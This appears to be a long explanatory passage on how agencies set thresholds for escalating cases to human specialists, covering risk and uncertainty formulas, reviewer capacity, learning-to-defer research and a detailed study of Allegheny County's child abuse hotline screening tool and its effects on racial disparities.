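Someone has to set the threshold, the score high enough to trigger action. For Britain's benefits department, it would be the score at which software moves a claimant's letter up the queue. If the threshold is too high, letters from desperate claimants wait with the routine ones. If it is too low, so many letters move up that doing so saves no time. The right level depends on what a review costs, how much harm it prevents and how many reviews the staff can do.

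### Two formulas

Let p be the probability that a case needs a specialist, c the cost of reviewing it, and L the harm that a review would prevent if the case does need one. Leaving the case in ordinary handling has an expected cost of p × L. Escalating it costs c, whether or not the specialist finds anything. Escalation is therefore cheaper when p × L exceeds c, which gives the risk rule:

escalate when p > c / L

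If the harm from one missed case equals the cost of 50 reviews, the threshold is 1/50, or 2 percent. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), a paper on software that can pay experts for answers, gives a more general version of this condition, in which consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

The cost c includes the reviewer's salary, the delay and any intrusion on the person, so different responses to the same case need different thresholds. With L at 50, a private conversation with a c of 1 is worth offering at a risk of 2 percent, while a home visit with a c of 10, mostly from distress to the family, needs a risk of 20 percent. L includes only the harm that a review would prevent. If specialists recognise the problem in only four out of five cases that have it, L falls from 50 to 40 and the threshold for the conversation rises to 2.5 percent.

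The uncertainty rule starts from the system's confidence in its own decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive it for language models that can either act or ask a person. If the system is right with probability q, acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − q) × the cost of an error, and asking costs one review. The system should therefore

escalate when q < 1 − (review cost / error cost)

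If an error costs four times as much as a review, the confidence threshold is 75 percent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost if the system's confidence estimates are calibrated. A calibrated system is right in 75 percent of the cases where it reports 75 percent confidence.

### Where the formulas disagree

Suppose a system is 97 percent sure that a person is not vulnerable. If its designers weigh every error as heavily as four reviews, acting alone has an expected loss of 0.03 × 4 = 0.12 reviews. That is less than the one review needed for escalation, so the system acts alone. But if they weigh missing a vulnerable person as heavily as 50 reviews, the expected loss is 1.5 reviews, and the system escalates the case under the risk rule.

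This conflict comes from giving every error the same weight, not from the algebra. If 98 percent of a system's mistakes, such as wrongly deleting a joke, are weighted at three reviews each and the other 2 percent at 50, the average is about four. That average describes the system's mistakes well overall but is far too low for the mistake that matters most. With a weight of 50 for that mistake, the uncertainty rule's threshold rises to 98 percent, and the system escalates under both rules.

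The rules also give different results when the system estimates a 97 percent probability that a person *is* vulnerable. The uncertainty rule lets the system act alone, perhaps by sending a leaflet, because its confidence is high, while the risk rule sends the case to a specialist because p is high. A routing system should therefore use the risk rule to decide who needs a specialist. It can add the uncertainty rule for cases, like the insults in regional slang, where the only problem is that the software may have misclassified them.

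Both rules depend on accurate probabilities. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, so a system that overstates its confidence by 10 percentage points acts alone at a true confidence of 65 percent when its designers intended 75. Much smaller biases matter under the risk rule. If the threshold is 2 percent, a system that reports a 1 percent risk for people whose true risk is 3 percent leaves them all in ordinary handling. Finding this error takes many reviews, because among 500 such people, about 15 would need a specialist, compared with the five the system predicted. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that a single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

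### Three hundred reviews for 10,000 cases

Neither formula guarantees that the available staff can review every escalated case. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive, 1 percent of them need a specialist, and the staff can review 300. The same score can be used with either of two thresholds.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% |
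| Escalated cases that need a specialist | 90 | 70 |
| Needless escalations | 495 | 198 |
| Total escalated | 585 | 268 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 30 |

The looser threshold flags 585 cases, almost twice as many as the 300 places available. If reviewers take these cases in random order, they will reach only about 46 of the 90 people who need a specialist. The stricter threshold gets 70 such people to a specialist and leaves 32 places free. Reviewers could also start with the highest scores and stop after 300 cases, which would find about 72. This in effect sets the threshold at the score of the 300th case.

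Of the 317 cases between the two thresholds, 20 (6.3 percent) need a specialist. That is well above the 2 percent at which a review is justified when L is 50 times c. Reviewing them all would take 317 reviews and prevent harm equivalent to the cost of 1,000 reviews. The agency leaves these cases unreviewed because it lacks staff, and it should record that reason, since a budget holder might otherwise take the threshold as a judgement that these people are safe.

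A short second check could recover some of the loss. Suppose frontline staff make a five-minute call in each of the 585 cases, then refer 90 percent of the people who need a specialist and 40 percent of the rest. Specialists would receive 81 people who need them and 198 who do not, and the total of 279 is within their capacity. This would identify 11 more people who need a specialist than the stricter threshold would.

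The gain depends on who does the checking. If the specialists make the calls themselves, and each call takes a tenth as long as a review, they have time for only about 241 full reviews. Taking the 279 remaining cases in random order, they would reach about 70 people who need a specialist, no more than under the stricter threshold. The check must also add information, because a colleague who sees only the score can achieve no more than a stricter threshold would.

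Agencies can also hire reviewers or buy a better model. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options using records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Its model predicted how long newly registered people would stay unemployed and explained 15 percent of the variation, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15 percent of spells were long-term, meaning they lasted more than a year. An employment office that could screen 10 percent of jobseekers would find 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and one that could screen 25 percent would find 56 percent. To find three-quarters of them, it would need to screen about 40 percent.

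They conclude that adding a point of screening capacity usually finds more people than adding a point of explained variation, unless the model explains almost nothing or almost everything. An agency still has to compare prices, because a point of one may cost much more than a point of the other. Their measure also leaves out any harm from needless escalations. That is reasonable for career advice, but needless investigations can harm families, so an agency that investigates families cannot make up for a weak model by visiting four in ten of them.

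### From the reject option to learning to defer

Engineers first encountered the threshold problem in machines that read print. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) considered letters corrupted by worn type or electrical noise. Such a machine can leave a letter unclassified instead of guessing, which later researchers called the reject option. Chow framed the problem either as minimising the expected cost of the machine's decisions or as minimising its errors for a given rate of rejection. An agency with 300 places faces the second version, in which rejections are capped. Later "bounded abstention" models also limit the share of rejected cases but allow different errors to have different costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) extends these models.

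*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two classes, where a rejection means handing the case to a reviewer. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the machine decides alone when the probability of the positive class is above 80 percent or below 20 percent, and rejects the cases in between. This applies the uncertainty rule at both ends of the scale. The rule gives every rejection the same cost, which implies that the reviewer is equally good at every case.

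Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result learning to defer. Their system learns when to pass a case on by estimating whether the model or the human will do worse on it. In one of their examples, a model is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, so the reject option would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at it, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same reasoning applies to a reviewer who is biased against some group. The paper proves that learning to defer reduces to the reject option when the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

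Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad and consulting the expert has no downside, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. They also gave a training method that leads to this policy, given enough data and a flexible enough model. It trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so training can favor accuracy on the cases the classifier will keep over accuracy on those it will hand over.

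That specialisation is risky when reviewers are scarce. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that such a classifier is weakest on the cases it was meant to pass on, which it must decide itself if the experts are unavailable. They train the parts separately, then assign cases to minimise the total cost of errors within each person's workload limit. In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods.

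Learning to defer has a more basic limitation for vulnerable people, because most of this work measures success by whether the final label is correct. A specialist may be no better than software at labelling a file, yet be able to stop a removal or win a child's trust. A system that compares only accuracy will undervalue that specialist, so designers have to include those benefits in L.

### Busy reviewers and tired reviewers

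Much of the theory still assumes that experts are available and consistent. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis does not cover limits on experts' availability or changes in their behaviour. Other researchers have started with those problems.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, studied platforms that send posts to human moderators when a harm score falls between two fixed thresholds. Too many posts fall in this band at busy times, so the queue grows, while at quiet times moderators could also be checking posts just outside it. Their method instead sends a post for review when the expected loss from leaving it unreviewed outweighs the delay it would cause to others, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations this did substantially better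 than rules that ignored congestion. They also found that moderators' time is sometimes better spent on types of post that are less borderline on average but vary more in how harmful they are.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the uncertainty rule for the backlog. It replaces the fixed cost of a review with a marginal cost, which also counts the extra waiting the review imposes on later cases. Suppose an error has a cost of 50 and a review has a marginal cost of 1 when the queue is empty. The system then escalates cases below 98 percent confidence. If a long queue raises the marginal cost to 5, it escalates only cases below 90 percent. In tests on medical exam questions, the adjustment made a large difference when queries piled up and none when experts could answer every query immediately.

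Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback only on cases it escalates. If its first few answers to a rare type of question happen to be correct, it may stop escalating that type, and later reviews would never correct the inflated estimate of its accuracy. Their method therefore uses a deliberately low estimate until enough reviews have come back, so the system escalates more when it has little evidence. This is a good policy for rare kinds of vulnerability, which almost by definition produce few reviews.

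A threshold that moves with reviewers' workload is harder to defend when the cases are people. Two applicants with the same history and the same score could be treated differently because one arrived on a quiet day and the other after a rescue ship docked. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, when the queue is full, the system accepts every remaining answer without review. An agency could let the threshold move for low-stakes cases, keep it fixed for high-stakes ones, and call in more staff when the queue is full.

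*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) assumes that experts get tired, whereas Saketos and colleagues assume that they are always right. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.74 percent in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. Its system tracks the expert's recent accuracy and leaves more cases to the software when that accuracy drops. In a test using real answers from three people who had labelled images, overall accuracy was 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also showed gains, but they used simulated experts, and the X-ray tests exaggerated fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

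Giving a tired radiologist's cases to software may be sensible if the software reads scans well, but a torture survivor whose interviewer is exhausted needs a different interviewer or a later appointment. Mou and colleagues themselves warn that shifting cases to the model can reduce human oversight, and that employers could use the records of experts' accuracy to monitor individual workers.

### Whether such harms can have a price

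The risk rule requires someone to decide how many reviews a missed case is worth. Many people will find that offensive when the missed case is a beaten child or a refugee sent back to torture. These harms have no market price, and the person who suffers them is not the one who benefits from the reviewer time saved. A number such as L = 50c may also make a guess look more precise than it is.

Any threshold implies a value for L relative to c, whether or not anyone states it. An agency that escalates at 10 percent acts as if L were 10 times c, and one that escalates at 2 percent acts as if L were 50 times c. Suppose the agency in the capacity example had enough staff for either threshold and still chose the stricter one. It would save 317 reviews and miss 20 more people, which makes sense only if it values finding each of them at less than about 16 reviews.

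Medical researchers make the implied price explicit in decision curve analysis. *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, a study of screening for eye disease, gives the standard formula, in which n is the number of people screened and t the threshold:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 2 percent, the weight on each false positive is 2/98, so finding one person who needs help offsets 49 needless escalations. At 10 percent, it offsets nine. According to the study, some doctors might act on a 10 percent risk of a blinding disease, while more cautious ones would wait for 20 percent. *Preparing for the bedside* set the threshold for its postpartum depression model below 50 percent on the assumption that follow-up does minimal harm at a tolerable cost, which is a judgement about c and L even without a number for either.

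The reply shows that a choice is unavoidable, but not that any particular trade-off between staff time and missed cases is right. Someone can consistently believe that no saving of staff time justifies returning a person to torture. With finite staff, that belief becomes an argument for hiring more reviewers, or for making ordinary handling safe enough that a missed case does less damage. The trade-off implied by a threshold also may not reflect anyone's considered judgement. With only 300 places, the stricter threshold is a result of the budget, and the people who set the budget should have to answer for it.

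Agencies do not need to know exactly how large L is relative to c. If managers, specialists and people who have been through the system agree only that L is between 20 and 100 times c, the threshold is between 1 and 5 percent. A case with a 7 percent risk then goes to a specialist whichever figure is right, and only cases between 1 and 5 percent remain in dispute. It may help to ask how many needless reviews people would accept to find one person who needed help, since that is easier to answer than how much a child's safety is worth.

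### When a fixed rule should outrank a score

Some cases should go to a specialist whatever their score. The clearest are those where the law gives officials no discretion to act on a low score. An unaccompanied child, for example, must have a representative.

A fixed rule is also better when the harm is so great that the threshold falls below anything a score can measure. The four-month-old with the bruised cheek is such a case. If an agency would do 500 reviews to avoid missing one abused infant, the threshold is 0.2 percent. Few agencies have enough verified outcomes for infants with such injuries to tell a true risk of 0.1 percent from one of 0.3 percent. A model that relies on past reports might also give the boy a low score because he is too young to have any. North Carolina's rule on unexplained injuries avoids these problems, and a hotline worker can apply it during the call.

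Requests for a human belong in the same group, because making someone wait for a score to confirm the request would defeat its purpose.

Simple rules may lose less accuracy than designers expect. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared their full model with a decision tree four questions deep, which fits on a single sheet of paper. The tree found between 1 and 8 percent fewer of the people most at risk, a loss the agency could make up by screening more people. Caseworkers can also explain the tree to the people being screened.

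But fixed rules use up places. If they send 120 of the 10,000 cases to specialists, 180 places remain for people who can be identified only by their score. If a broad rule, such as escalating everyone who mentions feeling low, sends 600 cases, that is twice the number of places, and it crowds out the infant. A fixed rule should therefore cover a narrow group at risk of grave harm and depend on a fact that staff can check quickly. For broader groups, staff can use a score to sort cases, perhaps with a different default for each band of scores, as at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

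A rule can override a low score to escalate a case, but it should not override a high score to keep a case in ordinary handling. The EU's 20 percent nationality rule illustrates the danger, because it can put a gay applicant in the faster procedure.

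## Setting defaults and overrides in child welfare screening

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, calculates a risk score for each family reported to its child abuse hotline. When the score is near the top or bottom of the scale, the software selects "investigate" or "do not investigate" by default, and a person can override that choice. The county introduced the score in August 2016, so researchers have had time to measure its effects and how staff respond to it.

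### From the phone call to the score

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that meets the state's definition of abuse, so the score plays no part in those decisions. Hotline screeners have discretion over the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. In the data analysed in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), these discretionary reports made up 85 percent of the total, and the county investigated 44 percent of them. Escalation here means an investigation, which can lead to services, monitoring or, in severe cases, court-ordered removal of the child.

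Before 2016, screeners in Allegheny County relied on their own judgement. They could search a county database that links child welfare records with court, jail and other service records, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found, and they almost never learned what became of the families. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) reports that screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones.

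The Allegheny Family Screening Tool summarises those records as a number. A university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan built the first version from nearly 77,000 past referrals, with 800 pieces of information available for each. That version predicted whether a child would be reported again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports, because a family can be reported repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now estimates how likely a judge is to order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates.

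Suppose a teacher reports that a nine-year-old girl comes to school hungry and in dirty clothes. The screener takes the details, checks the names against the database and adds the rest of the household, including a four-year-old brother. The software then draws on the children's birth records and on earlier reports, court records and jail records about the children, their parents and anyone accused of harming them. It does not use race as a predictor. It gives each child a score from 1 to 20 and passes on only the highest, so if the girl scores 14 and her brother 18, the household's score is 18.

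Taking the highest score gives a family with five children more chances of a high score than a family with one child. The effect is probably modest, since siblings' scores tend to be close. It may be larger for Black children, because referrals involving them in Allegheny tend to involve more children.

The scores are easy to misread because they only rank children by risk, and the risk rises by very different amounts from one score to the next. In a similar tool in Colorado, a score of 15 corresponds to a 14 percent chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20, the highest, to a 48 percent chance. Even a child with the highest score is slightly more likely than not to stay at home during that time. The Colorado software displayed these percentages, but workers seem to have used only the 1 to 20 scores in their discussions.

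### The two defaults

The county's 2024 review sets out these rules for discretionary reports, and Rittenhouse and colleagues add what it takes to depart from them.

| Highest score | Children in the household | What the screener sees | Default | Departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", without the number | Investigate | A supervisor must explicitly approve closing the report |
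| 1 to 12 | All aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without the number | Do not investigate | Staff can choose to investigate without special approval |
| Any other combination | | The number | None | Staff decide case by case |

These appear to be the current rules. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who revised their paper in May 2026, still treat 1 to 12 and 18 to 20 as the latest score bands. As of October 2026, the county described the tool as in use on its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, but gave no cut-offs there. The low-risk default has changed most. It did not exist before November 2018, and at first it applied only when the score was below 10 and every child was over 11, which covered about 4 percent of referrals. The county widened it to its present form in October 2019.

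The teacher's report defaults to investigation because the boy scored 18. If the highest score had been 12, no default would have applied, since a four-year-old lives in the home, and the screener would have seen the score and made a recommendation. The default to no investigation never applies when a young child lives in the home, however low the score is, so the age rule can only increase scrutiny of a case.

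Adding an investigation also takes less effort than refusing one. That suits an agency that considers a missed case much worse than a needless home visit. One weakness is that the software hides the score when a default applies, so a supervisor considering an override cannot tell an 18 from a 20.

The score is used only at the hotline, and investigators and later caseworkers never see it. This matters because the tool predicts removal, and the people who investigate a family influence whether removal happens. If they saw a score of 20 and became readier to seek removal, the prediction would help cause the outcome it predicted, and the extra removals would later enter the data used to update the model.

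A recent experiment suggests that seeing a risk score changes decisions about foster placement and services. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the case records for a random selection of children. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no sign that it widened racial disparities. These changes may well have been good for the children, but they show why an agency should decide deliberately who sees a score, since giving it to the staff who handle removals is a much bigger step than giving it to hotline staff.

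### What changed for children in Allegheny

Much of the research on the tool comes from people with a stake in it. The county wrote the 2024 review itself. It hired the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates to examine how staff adopted the tool, and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to evaluate its effects. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who wrote the 2026 paper with a third researcher, built the tool under contract, still work with the county and have interests in a company that does data analytics consulting. They disclose these ties. The ties are a reason to give extra weight to results that rest on random assignment or on outcomes outside the agency's control, though they don't make the researchers' numbers wrong.

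Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince published their first evaluation in 2019. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, it followed trends for 17 months and had limited power to detect effects, but suggested that decisions became more accurate, particularly for White children. Their second evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely because of cases under the high-risk default. The chance of a new report within 180 days fell by 1.2 points among investigated families and 1.4 points among the others.

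Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points. But they also fell by 1.5 points after abuse reports, for which the county does not use the score, so something else probably caused part of the drop. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policy changes that came with it, or say what would have happened without the pandemic.

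Rittenhouse and colleagues examined 79,725 discretionary referrals from 2010 to September 2019, before the pandemic. They counted a case as missed when the county declined to investigate and a child from that referral entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of referrals involving White children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. High-scoring referrals, where the default is to investigate, accounted for the improvement.

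Whether needless investigations also fell depends on how "needless" is defined. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell at every level of risk, by 18 percent for both groups. Investigations that led to no foster placement became rarer at low and medium scores but more common at high ones. The increase would be expected from a default to investigate, which brings in many families whose children will stay at home. The visit may have helped some of those families and only frightened others.

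Families close to the cut-off provide better evidence on whether such visits help. A household just short of the high-risk default differs little from one that just qualifies, but only the second gets an automatic recommendation to investigate. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) uses this kind of jump in recommendations to estimate the effects of investigations. Children just above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the two months after the report. The rise in preventive care makes it less likely that injuries only appeared to fall because frightened parents kept injured children away from doctors. Investigations also made parents more likely to go to jail, although the researchers attribute the health gains to the investigation itself and not to jailing or removal.

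This is the most direct support for the high-risk default, but it applies to families near the cut-off and gives little indication of what would happen if the county lowered the threshold to 15 or 10.

### A trial without a default

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county (Larimer, according to the Allegheny review). They did not design the tool, but the trial was part of a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led. The score again ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. It came with no default, and workers could ignore it. Teams of about six met each weekday morning, read out each new report, discussed it and decided unanimously whether to investigate.

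From November 2020 to March 2022, the software randomly showed the scores for some households and withheld them for others. The trial covered 4,681 children. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then looked at hospital records, which neither the hotline nor the tool's developers control. Among 3,431 children from the first year, those in the group without scores averaged 0.21 later hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score cut this by 0.06, or 29 percent. Visits for cancer and COVID-19 did not change, which suggests families were not just avoiding hospitals.

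The teams investigated different families, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Children they left uninvestigated came to less harm when the score was available, and investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they checked, up from 6 percent. The Colorado model uses the family's past and a few other facts, but not the new allegation. Meeting notes suggest that because the score summarized that history, workers paid more attention to what the caller had just said, to the other children in the home and to who had custody.

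Grimon and Mills also used the trial to estimate the effect of a rule requiring an investigation above a certain score, and concluded that it would probably not help. Workers were already recognising high-scoring children who would come to little harm, and a strict rule would have sent investigators to them anyway.

The Colorado estimate may not contradict the Allegheny results, where the high-risk default seems to have produced much of the benefit. The Colorado estimate is for a compulsory rule, whereas Allegheny's supervisors can override their default. A team of six that decides by consensus may also need a default less than a single screener with a supervisor does. A trial that randomly assigned the default while showing everyone the score would settle the question, but none has been done.

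### Why some studies credit the tool and others the workers

Before Allegheny adopted the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Rittenhouse and colleagues find that this gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterwards, or 31 percent. Among referrals with the same score, the gap narrowed by 3.1 points, from 6.4. The change was largest for scores from 18 to 20, where the gap shrank by 6 points, or about two-thirds. The gap in removals within three months also fell by an estimated 1.7 points, though this figure is less certain.

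The county's review gives larger figures. It reports that the tool cut the investigation gap among the highest-risk referrals by 83 percent. That number comes from an earlier draft, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), which used a narrower top band of scores. The review also credits Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince with finding a 100 percent reduction in the removal gap. In their own summary, they write only that racial differences in the longer-term outcomes generally narrowed but did not disappear.

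In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the decisions Allegheny's staff made using the tool with those the tool would have produced alone. With the algorithm alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 points higher for Black children than for White children. The workers reduced the difference to 9 points.

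Both can be right, because they start from different places.

| Who decides | Black–White gap in investigations | Study |
|---|---:|---|
| Screeners without the tool | 10.9 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | About 7.6 points | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
| Screeners with the tool | 9 points | Cheng and colleagues |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 20 points | Cheng and colleagues |

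The samples and years differ, so the rows can be compared only roughly. But the two estimates of the gap for screeners using the tool are close, and both are smaller than the gap for screeners alone or the tool alone. Whether the tool or the screeners appear to narrow the gap depends on which one is the baseline.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's comparison is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work without people. They are right, so the comparison is a poor test of what the county gained in 2016, but it is still useful for judging what the county would lose by abolishing overrides, an option a budget-conscious agency might well consider.

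People and software probably improve on each other's decisions because they make different errors. The high-risk default seems to have screened in White families with worrying records whom screeners used to screen out. Workers told Cheng and colleagues that they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what the algorithm could not know. This would let them discount some scores that reflected a long record more than present danger.

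The gap can therefore narrow without fewer investigations of Black families. In Allegheny, much of the change may have come from investigating more White families. That could be good for White children, whose missed cases fell by 22 percent, compared with 11 percent for Black children, but it does little for a Black parent who complains that investigators visit too often.

In the Colorado trial, by contrast, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-scoring Black child than other low-scoring children. With the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups being compared had as few as 23, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. The overall racial gap in investigations roughly halved, but the change was not statistically significant.

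Comparing families with the same score also assumes that the score means the same thing for everyone. If agencies have recorded more about Black families than about equally safe White ones, treating equal scores equally will still lead to too many investigations of Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing children with the same later outcome, defined as whether they would enter foster care within six months if left at home. On that measure, the unjustified gap fell from roughly 9 or 10 points to 6 or 7. Foster care placement is itself an agency decision, so this comparison reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

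*Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analyzed more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. Where agencies adopted predictive models, confirmed maltreatment became less common among Black and Hispanic children and more common among high-risk children.

### How often staff override, and whether they should

In the tool's early days, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the recommendations to investigate at scores of 18 or more, although the county called these recommendations "mandatory" (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2018, *A Case Study of Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making in Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*). Screeners' decisions also followed their own ratings of risk and safety more closely than they followed the score.

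A fault during the first year caused the tool to display some wrong scores, which provided a test of whether staff followed it blindly. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they could not see, better than the wrong ones on the screen. The screeners had the same records as the tool and also the caller's account, so they could sense when a score did not fit. The test was limited because few scores were affected and most of the errors were small. Screeners might find it harder to resist a badly wrong score presented with confidence, and general research on deference to machines gives some reason to worry about this.

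Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), which the county's review summarises. Staff did not know which data the tool used or how much each item counted, and some reran it with slightly altered information to see what changed the score. The available training evidently did not answer their questions. Some felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required, and thought that nobody listened to their feedback.

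The same staff often overrode the tool but sometimes felt unable to. Both findings can be true, because a supervisor may readily overrule a score when the allegation is plainly trivial, while a screener with a vague doubt at the end of a shift may let the default stand. An average override rate doesn't show the difference between these cases.

The override rate also cannot show whether supervisors close the right reports. Suppose that 10 in every 100 children under the high-risk default would be seriously injured if nobody investigated, and that supervisors close 100 such reports. The override rate is the same whether two of those children are later injured, which would mean the supervisors are good at recognising families who are safer than their scores indicate, or ten are, which would mean they did no better than choosing at random.

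Supervisors can learn which overrides help only if someone tells them how the cases turned out. Allegheny has said it plans to give screeners tailored feedback on when their overrides improve or weaken decisions. It also plans a training module on how the tool works and is considering showing separate scores for different outcomes instead of a single score.

### The case against predicting removal

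Critics say that the tool predicts what the child welfare system does, not what happens to children. A removal requires a report, an investigator and a judge. Children who suffer undiscovered harm count as successes in the data, and the model learns any prejudice in past removals. The county has known of this objection since at least 2019, when it addressed it in its *Frequently-Asked Questions*. Yet the county still says on its current web page that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Another version of the page refers to future involvement in child welfare, which is much closer to what the tool measures.

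Hospital records provide the best evidence that removal, though a biased measure of harm, still carries information about it. In a Colorado county, children with higher scores had more of the injuries and emergency visits associated with maltreatment, although the developers never had access to those records. This held across racial and income groups. The degree of bias may vary from place to place, however, and that county is 92 percent White.

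A related complaint is that the data cover some families more fully than others. A mother who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record with the county, while one who pays a private clinic may leave none. Defenders answer that screeners could already see nearly all the data the model uses, and that they used it inconsistently before the tool was introduced. They also point to research linking poverty to maltreatment, some of which suggests that the link is causal. But these arguments mainly concern families who have too many records, and the opposite error gets less attention. A wealthy household, or one that has just moved to the county, may score low because the database has no records on it. If its children are older, the default could then be not to investigate.

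The problem is worse for parents with disabilities, because many depend on public services that keep records. The Associated Press has reported that the tool may flag such parents and that it came under scrutiny from the US Justice Department. Colorado's designers left disability, race and ethnicity out of their model. This is a sensible but partial precaution, since other records can still indicate disability. An agency could test for this by checking whether parents with disabilities receive higher scores than other parents whose children later come to equal harm.

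Families object to being watched, whether or not the screening makes errors. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, for *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*. The responses were mostly negative. Participants felt that prediction extended surveillance by an agency they saw as punitive, and thought the money spent on it would do more good if it went directly to families. They also wanted affected families to have more say.

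The county replies that these concerns did not appear justified, that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, and that some were really complaining about child welfare in general. The point about evidence is fair, but a parent can accept every figure on racial gaps and still object to a county searching her jail and court records because a neighbour made a phone call. Families also have little chance to object in an individual case. In Colorado, if the agency closes a report without further contact, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

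In an ethical analysis that the county publishes and calls independent, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill found the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than what it replaced. That comparison supports using the score over unaided judgement, but it is a weaker argument against investigating fewer families and spending more on helping them.

### Places that stopped, and tools that read text

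Oregon halted its screening algorithm in 2022 after concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families. California's Department of Social Services abandoned plans for a predictive tool, partly for the same reason. It did so even though researchers, including Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, had found the California model more accurate than the manual risk questionnaire already in use. When each method classified a group of the same size as very high risk, 74.9 percent of the model's group entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the questionnaire's.

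A state that drops an algorithm returns to questionnaires and judgement, which have racial gaps of their own. But accuracy in a proof of concept does not establish that a tool will be fair once staff use it, and neither state could have known in advance how its workers would respond. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties were using such tools in 2024. Rittenhouse and colleagues themselves advise other places not to assume that Allegheny's results will carry over.

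None of these studies tests a language model. The Allegheny and Colorado tools are statistical models that weigh items in a database. A language model could read the caller's account, which Colorado's tool leaves to people. That might help catch an overlooked detail, but it might also undo the division of labour behind the Colorado results, in which software summarised the past while workers concentrated on the new allegation. An agency that wants software to summarise or rate hotline calls would therefore need a new trial. The county expected in 2024 that controversy over language models might increase resistance to algorithms in child welfare.

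### What a default should and should not do

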